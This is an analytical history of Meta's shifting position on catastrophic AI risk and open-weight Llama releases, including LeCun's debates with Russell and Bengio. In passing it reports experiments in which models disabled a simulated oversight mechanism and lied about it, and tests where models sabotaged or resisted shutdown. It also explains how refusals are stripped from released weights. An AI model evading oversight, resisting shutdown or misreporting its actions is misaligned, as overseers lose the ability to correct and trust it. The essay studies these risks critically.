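# Meta and catastrophic AI risk: from dismissing it to building a superintelligence lab, 2017–2026

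## Meta's AI organisation and what releasing a model's weights means

Meta Platforms, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the world's large developers of artificial intelligence. Up to 2024 its leaders called catastrophic risk from AI far-fetched, and the company let anyone download its best models. In February 2025 it published its first policy on catastrophic AI risk. That summer its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new organisation to build "superintelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) relayed the November news that the company's chief AI scientist was leaving. In April 2026 Meta released a leading model that nobody outside the company could download. From August 2026 it went back to downloadable models, and Zuckerberg defended them with a new argument about existential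 risk, the danger that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. This section explains who made these decisions and what Meta gave away when it made its models downloadable.

### Who decides at Meta

Zuckerberg ultimately has the final say at Meta because he controls most of the shareholder votes. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares on April 1, 2026, and 60.8% of all votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. His share of the company's economic value is much smaller, about 13% by the figures in Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a British pension investor's notice of how it would vote.

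Outside shareholders have tried to change this. Backers of a one-share-one-vote proposal say that 84% of outside shareholders supported it in 2024, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page on the site of the investor network PRI. On the 2026 numbers, that support would be about a third of the total vote. A proposal on the share structure was on the ballot again in May 2026, and the board opposed it. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders at the meeting voted down a slate of outside investors' proposals.

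Because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, Meta counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a majority of independent directors, though it has chosen to have one. The board's audit and privacy committee oversees whether products, including generative AI, comply with the rules. A risk and strategy committee, which dates from June 2025 and met twice that year, considers how growth plans fit with the company's exposure to risk. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or replace any of these directors, and Meta itself lists the company's overall direction and product strategy as his responsibility. Even if he did not originate every decision about releasing models, no coalition of investors could have outvoted him on one, so his reasons matter more than a chief executive's would at a company with scattered ownership.

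Below Zuckerberg, research and products were largely separate. The research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), was founded in 2013 with Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, as its director. LeCun ran FAIR until 2017 and was chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, began directing the laboratory in 2023 and announced her departure in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

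In June 2022 Meta distributed its AI work among its product teams, reasoning that a centralised unit often fails to get its research into products (Meta, 2022). The first version of Llama, Meta's family of large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to generate text), still came out of FAIR, in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the Llama paper's authors left the company within months of its publication. A separate product group, which LeCun calls the "GenAI organization", made the later versions. LeCun says Zuckerberg sidelined this whole group after Llama 4 disappointed (Small, 2026).

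LeCun's title of chief AI scientist is therefore a little misleading, because he did not run the Llama programme. Outsiders sometimes treated him as the person in charge of Meta's AI, and campaigners who wanted a different licence for Llama addressed their appeal to both Zuckerberg and LeCun. *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role* (2025) quotes a post in which LeCun wrote that the job "has always been focused on long-term AI research". The Decoder reports that after leaving, he complained to interviewers that the product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones. That complaint shifts the blame for Llama 4 to others, so it deserves some scepticism, but it is consistent with the reporting lines. LeCun answered first to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, and from 2025 to Alexandr Wang, the head of the new superintelligence organisation. LeCun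 was a senior colleague whose arguments against AI catastrophe reached a large audience, but other people decided whether to release a model.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A much smaller program uses them to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights contain everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a tendency to refuse certain requests.

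*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a range of ways to release a model, from giving outsiders no access to releasing everything. In a closed release, users reach the model only through the developer's own products or through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it a little further on their own examples, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them. The report puts Llama 4 in this group.

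"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", though Meta's executives nearly always mean open weights when they say it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, applies the term only to AI that people may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. Besides the weights, the developer must publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama does not meet this definition. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation objected that Meta restricted what people could do with Llama 3 and who could use it, and that the newer licences shut out people in the European Union. Bengio and colleagues also do not count Llama as open source, because of its licence conditions and because Meta withholds the training code.

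That gap is serious for someone who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does. It matters much less for catastrophic risk, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model, and licence terms will not deter someone with criminal plans.

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model will explain to any user how to make a dangerous toxin. If the release was closed, the company can correct the copy on its servers and give every user the corrected model within a day. It can also search its records for people who asked about the toxin and close their accounts. If the company released the weights, it can replace the file on its website, but anyone who already downloaded the original can still run it without an internet connection, and may have shared it with others. The company can't correct or count those copies.

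A model's built-in refusals offer limited protection once its weights are released. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but this behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove the refusals and keep the model's abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one person has to do this, because everyone else can then download the altered copy. They add that refusals can also weaken by accident when people with harmless aims train a model further on ordinary data.

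How much this matters depends on the model and on who is using it. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which stops many casual users but not determined ones. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues judge the danger from them to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

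None of these measures makes a release reversible. A developer that keeps a model closed can still choose to release it later, but only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief could remove the model's refusals just as a downloader can.

Releasing weights can still be reasonable. Researchers outside the company can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a closed one, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Many analysts therefore consider marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another one may add little risk. But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a long series of such small additions can add up to a large increase in risk.

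### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm. It covers two different kinds of disaster, and arguments about Meta often shift between them.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system's help. A terrorist group might use a model to plan the production of a pathogen, or criminals might use one to break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it, means that people can no longer steer an AI system, change it, confine it or switch it off, and have no realistic way of getting that power back.

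Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require a system with certain abilities, such as evading its monitors or copying itself to other machines. The system would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, and enough access to do damage. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, which shows how training can instil the wrong goal. In another experiment, models that had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Researchers built these situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

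Open weights plainly make misuse harder to prevent, but their effect on loss of control is much less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, though they say they will add it if evidence appears. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the answer. Evidence on loss of control is also thin for every kind of model, so its absence here is only mildly reassuring. Openness could plausibly increase the risk in at least two ways. If a downloaded model turns out to be good at evading monitors, its developer cannot correct every copy. Open weights also give anyone who wants to set an AI system loose deliberately the means to try.

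A closed model can also escape human control, perhaps inside the company building it and before any release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* treats open weights and loss of control as separate problems. Its priorities for open weights include testing worst-case misuse and finding ways to make a model unlearn dangerous skills. Its priorities for loss of control include checking whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy. If Meta keeps a model closed, it directly addresses worries about misuse but at best partly addresses worries about control.

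When Meta's leaders talk about the future, they also use the terms superintelligence and artificial general intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define as matching or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Meta has never defined superintelligence precisely, although it calls what it is building "personal superintelligence". In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as looking forward to advancing personal superintelligence "for people around the world".

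Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and those successors then do the next round of research, possibly faster and better. The worry is that the systems' abilities would grow faster than people could test them, and that people would come to rely on AI for the testing too. A laboratory could go through much of this process without releasing anything.

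### Belief, commitment and conduct

"Meta changed its mind about AI risk" could mean several things, each needing different evidence. Its leaders may say they believe something new. The evidence for this is usually interviews, posts and speeches, which show what they were willing to say in public and only indirectly what they think. The company may make written commitments, for instance to test each new model for certain dangers and hold it back if the results are bad enough. It may also change its conduct: which models it releases and in what form, which tests it runs, whom it hires and what it spends money on.

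A company may publish a risk policy because governments or customers expect one, even if its leaders still think the risk is remote. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and most efforts of this kind were voluntary, so having a policy is weak evidence that a company's leaders believe the risk is serious. What the policy requires the company to do is better evidence, and whether the company follows it when that is expensive is better still.

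A company's actions can also mislead. If it stops releasing weights, it may fear misuse, or it may want to charge for access and keep rivals from copying its work, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A decision is better evidence of concern for safety when it loses the company money or delays its work than when it is also profitable.

Belief, commitment and conduct also differ in how easily Meta can reverse them. Zuckerberg can quickly change his opinion, and the company can rewrite a policy it adopted voluntarily, but it cannot take back Llama weights that people have already downloaded.

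## Why Meta's leaders dismissed catastrophic risk, 2017–2024

Meta's leaders dismissed catastrophic AI risk well before the company had a large language model to release. Zuckerberg said little about his reasons, but LeCun explained his at length in essays, interviews and debates. He made five main claims, some much stronger than others: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate; language models will not lead to human-level AI; engineers can build guardrails into the goals of the systems that eventually reach that level; progress will be gradual enough for people to fix mistakes along the way; and good AI systems will stop bad ones.

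### Zuckerberg and Musk, 2017

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk" civilisation faced. He complained that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street, according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*. Soon afterwards Zuckerberg, answering viewers' questions in a live Facebook video, said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and that in some ways he thought it was "pretty irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017).

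Zuckerberg argued from AI's benefits, which he expected to improve people's lives in many ways within five to ten years. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him saying that anyone arguing against AI is "arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned in comments that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a computer vision conference, which Fortune interpreted as a retort.

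Neither man explained how AI would or would not cause a catastrophe. Safer cars are a good reason to develop AI, but they don't show whether a much more capable system could escape human control. The exchange shows Zuckerberg's attitude in 2017 more clearly than his reasons for it.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun set out his first claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, and among our primate ancestors intelligence helped individuals rise in the group. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for them. Even among animals the link is weak. Orangutans are highly intelligent but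 live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

In their 2019 essay, LeCun and Zador wrote that armies would almost certainly use AI as a weapon. At worst, they thought, superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command. Such a war would be a catastrophe caused by misuse, so LeCun was dismissing the risk of losing control of AI, not catastrophic risk as a whole.

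When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, several researchers disputed it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. They objected that a system can behave as if it wanted power without wanting it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

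Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 10%. If the robot leaves the person alone, it gets 0.9 points on average. If it presses the button, it gets the full point. A robot built only to maximize points will therefore press the button however small the chance of being switched off, without being programmed to fear or hate anyone. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining power.

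LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them goals without safeguards. He made five replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself.
- Designers would put safeguard terms in its objective, the quantity it tries to maximise.
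- They would also keep a way of adding new terms if it misbehaved.
- Any machine, however intelligent, is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

He wrote that building the robot without safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. Zador added that attacking people is dangerous for the robot because they will retaliate.

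In the example, the safeguards and the threat of retaliation act as a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is 0.3 points, the robot will leave the person alone unless the chance of being switched off is above 30%. So Russell is right about the robot he described, but a suitable penalty would change what it does, as LeCun says. They disagree about whether designers can find the right penalties for everything a powerful system might do.

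There are good reasons to doubt it. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. LeCun's first reply works for fetching coffee but not for a goal that is never finished, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example that started the argument. His third reply has a gap too, because a robot that judges everything by its present objective has a reason to stop people from changing that objective, just as it has a reason to stop them from switching it off.

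LeCun offered Facebook as an example of a company correcting its objectives. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook did change the objective, but only after the side effects had appeared. People can tolerate a late correction when the side effect is clickbait, but Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, worried that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

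Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. LeCun agreed in the end that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. But he still thought people were unlikely to accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

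### Language models as a dead end

In 2019 LeCun could also say that the whole argument was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he argued that the new systems did not change this because language models were not a path to human-level AI.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word and adding it to the text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun says these models lack, or have only in a primitive form, four abilities that intelligent systems need: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He estimates that a large model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text (roughly 10 trillion word fragments of about two bytes each). A four-year-old has taken in around 1,000 trillion bytes through the optic nerve (about 16,000 waking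 hours at about 20 megabytes a second), some 50 times as many. LeCun concludes that people get most of their knowledge from watching and acting in the world, and that text cannot replace this.

When LeCun made the same argument to TIME in January 2024, the interviewer objected that text contains the entire history of human knowledge, while a small child's eyes take in basic information about space and objects. The objection is serious because the number of bytes in a signal is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it. Each moment of vision largely repeats the one before, and children born blind still learn to reason despite receiving far less data by his measure.

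Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that LeCun also expected developers to abandon language models almost completely within a few years. More than three years later, the industry, including Meta, still depends on them.

LeCun's claim that language models cannot really reason has not held up well either. *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (Clark, 2024) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal their apparent reasoning was just repetition of answers from their training data. Less than a year later, in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and later systems have gone further. The Olympiad problems were new, so the models could not simply have repeated answers from their training data.

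LeCun responds that many reasoning systems are no longer pure language models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best one. LeCun counts this as search, which he says a pure language model lacks. The distinction is real, but it makes his original claim much narrower. People worried about what AI can do have little reason to care whether the reasoning happens inside the language model or in the software around it.

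Other parts of his position are harder to refute. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. Developers have done more than scale them up, so their progress does not contradict him. Results from mathematics contests are also of little help in judging his claims about the physical world, such as his 2024 remark that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and no AI system can.

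LeCun agreed with critics who said language models were not safe. "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future," he told reporters in 2023. His reassurance was therefore about a kind of AI that nobody had yet built, while Meta's product teams were building language models.

Some later tests support him on this. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, an unsigned online summary and so a weak source, lists 2025 findings that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and that xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than 90% of the time. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models also disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. All of these models may have been imitating people in their training text rather than calculating like Russell's robot. Still, the results count against the claim that a machine will protect itself only if somebody builds in the instinct.

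### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun's alternative, described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, is a system that plans its actions around explicit objectives. It uses a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action. A "cost module" turns the prediction into a single number that measures the system's discomfort, and the system looks for actions that keep this number low over the long run. A car built this way might evaluate driving straight through a junction, predict that another car may not stop, and slow down because a collision would push the number too high.

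LeCun's system would choose each action by minimising a cost function. One part of the function is hard-wired, so training cannot change it, and covers such things as damage to the system and violations of fixed rules. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. The design is attractive because the guardrails would affect every decision, whereas a language model learns good behaviour from examples, and an unusual request may get around what it has learned.

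On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave two examples of such rules: obey humans, and don't obey them if that would hurt other humans, "within limits". Somebody has to turn these phrases into a formula that a machine can compute, even in situations its designers never imagined. If the formula leaves out some kind of harm, a capable planner may find actions that score well but cause that harm, as in the coffee robot example. Bengio also pointed out in 2019 that learned critics tend to be biased, so the part of the system that predicts the scores could be wrong even if the rules were right.

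The design's hard-wired cost also includes damage to the system, which gives it an explicit motive to protect itself. This is awkward, since *Don't Fear the Terminator* had argued that people need not fear AI because it never had to evolve a survival instinct. Designers could give the rule about obeying humans more weight than the rule about damage, but safety would then depend on getting the weights right.

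LeCun accepts that nobody will have a mathematical proof that such a system is safe. He expects guardrails to fail sometimes and engineers to fix them, and calls it ridiculous to think a slight error would kill everyone.

### Jet engines and gradual progress

This confidence depends on the early mistakes being small enough to survive. LeCun thinks they will be, because he expects systems about as intelligent as a cat to come first, and engineers to add and improve guardrails as they make the systems smarter. He does not expect anyone to suddenly discover the secret of superintelligence and switch it on. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade, and probably much longer.

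His favourite comparison is the turbojet. He told Kahn and other reporters that asking about AI safety in 2023 was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of jet engines, which nobody had invented yet. Engineers then spent decades making jets extremely reliable. He argued in 2024 that they needed no general theory of safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. BOOM's *‘Preposterously Ridiculous’* quotes him as saying of AI systems that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

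Jets show that people can make a frightening technology very safe by improving it, but aviation also had outside oversight of a kind that LeCun did not want for AI. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, investigators study crashes, and authorities can ground a whole fleet. LeCun opposed proposals to license the training of very large AI models, and suspected that the companies behind those proposals wanted to suppress competition. Without an outside authority, if one company decides not to build a dangerous system, a rival may build it instead.

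People can also learn from a plane crash, but they might not get a second attempt after an AI system had taken control from humanity. LeCun trusted that people would test powerful systems thoroughly in "sandboxes", isolated environments where mistakes do no damage, before giving them power. But unlike an engine, a sufficiently capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

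Gradual progress would still be valuable because people could learn from weaker systems first, but it would not guarantee them much time to do so. LeCun thought human-level AI was a long way off partly because he believed language models could not reach it.

### Good AI against bad AI

If somebody built a dangerous system, LeCun expected better ones to defeat it. He told TIME that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good systems to police. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined a Russian system trying to influence how every American votes. In his scenario, each American would have an AI assistant at least as clever as the Russian system, and the assistant would discard the message like spam.

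The example is a favourable one because an assistant can screen propaganda before it reaches a reader, but it cannot stop a virus from infecting someone. A group that releases a pathogen may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and get that treatment to millions of people. When the TIME interviewer asked about this imbalance, LeCun cited a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, as finding that current models did not make it easier to plan a biological attack. He added that "future systems are a different story", and said that the good side should stay ahead by making progress quickly and openly, which was also part of his case for releasing weights.

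The interviewer then pointed out that police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. This may have been true in 2024, but it counts against relying on armed good people to control armed bad ones.

The argument has a further weakness when applied to loss of control, because the defending systems must themselves be controllable. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio interpreted Russell as worrying that defensive robots, which would have weapons, could also have misaligned goals. LeCun answered that they would resemble police with authority only over other AI systems. But designers cannot count on that limit if they cannot reliably give a system the right goals.

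### "Preposterous" and "complete B.S."

LeCun's slogans became better known than this reasoning. At a Meta press event in Paris in June 2023, he said it was "just preposterous" that people would accidentally create a superintelligent system that escaped before they realised what had happened. He told the BBC the same week that fears of an existential threat were "preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him as saying that AI would not take over the world and that the idea was "a projection of human nature on machines".

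On June 22, 2023, LeCun defended this position before a live audience in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". *Munk Dialogue with AI Debaters* (Munk Dialogues, 2023) lists Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark as speaking for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as speaking against.

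According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Mitchell thought superintelligence was not possible in the foreseeable future, while LeCun thought it was, although important elements were still missing. LeCun considered extinction from AI about as likely as an asteroid strike, while Tegmark put the risk above 10%.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, according to a reader who quoted the organisers' tally beneath von Wendt's account. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun's side, because the team that changes more minds wins. But the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The three-point shift could easily be noise, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted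 still thought AI was an existential threat.

LeCun made the "complete B.S." remark in an October 2024 Wall Street Journal profile, when asked whether AI systems would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, as quoted by Mind Matters. That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI had called for work on controlling AI much smarter than humans. LeCun saw no urgency, replying that people first needed a rough idea of how to build something smarter than a house cat, which nobody yet had, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

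Meta had a commercial interest in these opinions. It was giving away models that stricter rules might have stopped it from releasing, and Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that LeCun's employer favoured open source. But LeCun very probably believed what he said. He had made much the same argument in 2019, years before Llama, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he still called extinction fears wrong after leaving Meta.

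### Zuckerberg's goal of general intelligence

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that artificial general intelligence would be one of Meta's central goals. LeCun disliked the term. He told TIME that human intelligence "is not general at all", since people are good at some things and poor at others, and that he had lost the argument over the word. He did not object to the goal, because FAIR's mission was already human-level intelligence.

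Zuckerberg and LeCun differed more over how to get there. Zuckerberg had told employees in June 2023 that Meta would put generative AI "into every single one of our products", and the company was training Llama 3 when he announced the new goal. LeCun considered language models useful for products, but he expected human-level AI to need systems that learn how the physical world works. FAIR was only beginning to develop such systems.

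LeCun could dismiss fears about current models without contradicting himself, because he thought human-level AI was at least a decade away and would need a new design with guardrails built in from the start. But he also thought language models could not be controlled. If Zuckerberg believed that language models could reach general intelligence, he needed a different reason to think they would be safe.

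## The case for releasing Llama's weights, 2023–2024

In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended releasing Llama's weights in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that advanced AI would be safer if anyone could download it than if a few companies kept it to themselves. Meta had by then been giving out weights for more than a year, and the first set had leaked within about a week of its release.

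### From a leak to Llama 3.1

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on February 24, 2023, presented the first Llama as a model for researchers who lacked the infrastructure to study such systems. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers and organisations that applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially.

On March 3, someone on the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users put copies on other websites, and Meta filed takedown requests. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue open research despite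 the leak.

Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Zuckerberg to account for the leak. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter of June 6, 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023), they acknowledged that open models let outside researchers find flaws and help keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and they saw no sign that it had seriously assessed the risks beforehand.

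The senators pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while Llama wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, a finished product, to refuse such requests, while the first Llama was an unfinished model meant for research. But the senators' main point, that an open model "will always be available to bad actors" once a company has released it, doesn't depend on this example.

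They also asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be made public, for instance because it was highly capable at particular tasks. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. Meta published its first such policy in February 2025.

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 and let businesses use it too. The first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, followed in April 2024. Zuckerberg said the smaller one was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, so within nine months people could get similar abilities from much cheaper hardware. On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called it the first open model to match the best closed ones. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it.

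### The licence

Llama falls short of the definition of open source partly because of the conditions in its licence. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the main ones:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse.
- Anyone who uses Llama to build and distribute another AI model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.
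- Nobody may use the model for warfare, espionage, weapons development or the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things.

Earlier versions also banned developers from using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped this ban in July 2024.

The limit on large companies dates from Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Zuckerberg gave a milder explanation in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon were welcome to resell access to Llama, but Meta wanted a share of the revenue.

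In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accepted that Meta might want to limit competitors, but objected to any list of forbidden uses because nobody can tell in advance which uses will be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence allowed those uses.

Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. They must then delete the model, but Meta has to rely on them to do it.

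### What Meta hoped to gain

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial reasons. In the July letter he complained that Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and said he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He had told Patel that Apple sometimes refused to allow a feature.

Meta could have avoided that by building a model and keeping it private. Zuckerberg wanted outsiders to use Llama so that they would write tools for it, design chips around it and find cheaper ways to run it. Meta had similarly published its server and data centre designs through its Open Compute Project. Suppliers standardised on the designs, volumes went up and prices came down, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected the company to spend tens of billions on AI, perhaps $100 billion or more. If outsiders found a way to do that work 10% more efficiently,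 Meta would save $10 billion on a $100 billion bill.

He also thought Meta would lose little by giving Llama away. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so a free model did not undercut its revenue. And because he expected several companies to have similar models at any one time, releasing one would not give up a large lead.

Sceptics said Meta was late to AI and gave away a powerful model to open up the field, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). This is largely compatible with what Zuckerberg said himself. A company that earns its money elsewhere benefits when its rivals' main product becomes cheap. Meta's releases therefore made business sense whether or not they made anyone safer, so they are weak evidence that Zuckerberg believed the safety argument. He may well have believed it, but the argument has to be judged on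 its merits.

### The safety argument

Mark Zuckerberg said that open source would keep power from concentrating in "a small number of companies" and help society deploy AI more safely, as quoted in *Zuckerberg*, a notice on the Linux news site LWN. His letter divides the possible harms into intentional ones, meaning misuse, and unintentional ones. The unintentional harms include bad medical advice and loss of control, in which a system could copy itself or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment.

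On unintentional harm, he argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. He wrote that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason. He had told Patel that software gets "hardened" as more people test it, and that everyone can then upgrade together.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can often trace a software fault to particular lines of code, but finding a dangerous tendency among billions of weights is much harder. A bank is safe from a hole in its software once it installs the fix, even if a thief still has the old version. Fixing a model doesn't give the same protection, because someone who wants its help making a weapon can keep using the old version. Scrutiny may still help with unintended errors like bad medical advice, because the people running the model want them fixed.

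Zuckerberg had other reasons to think loss of control was unlikely. He told Patel that intelligence seemed separable from consciousness and agency, which is close to LeCun's view. He also thought physical limits would stop AI from becoming extremely intelligent overnight. Nobody had yet built a data centre that used a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant, and permits for power plants and transmission lines take years. These limits would slow a system that needed far more hardware to improve, but they would do less to slow one that improved by using its existing hardware more efficiently.

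He discussed misuse at greater length. He first suggested comparing a model with a search engine, since models learn largely from information already on the internet. That was a reasonable test for early Llama models, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. Patel asked him to imagine a model that could look at a photograph of a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. No search engine does that, even if every fact the model uses is already online. Patel thought current models were very far from this, but asked how Meta would prevent it, since anybody could retrain the weights.

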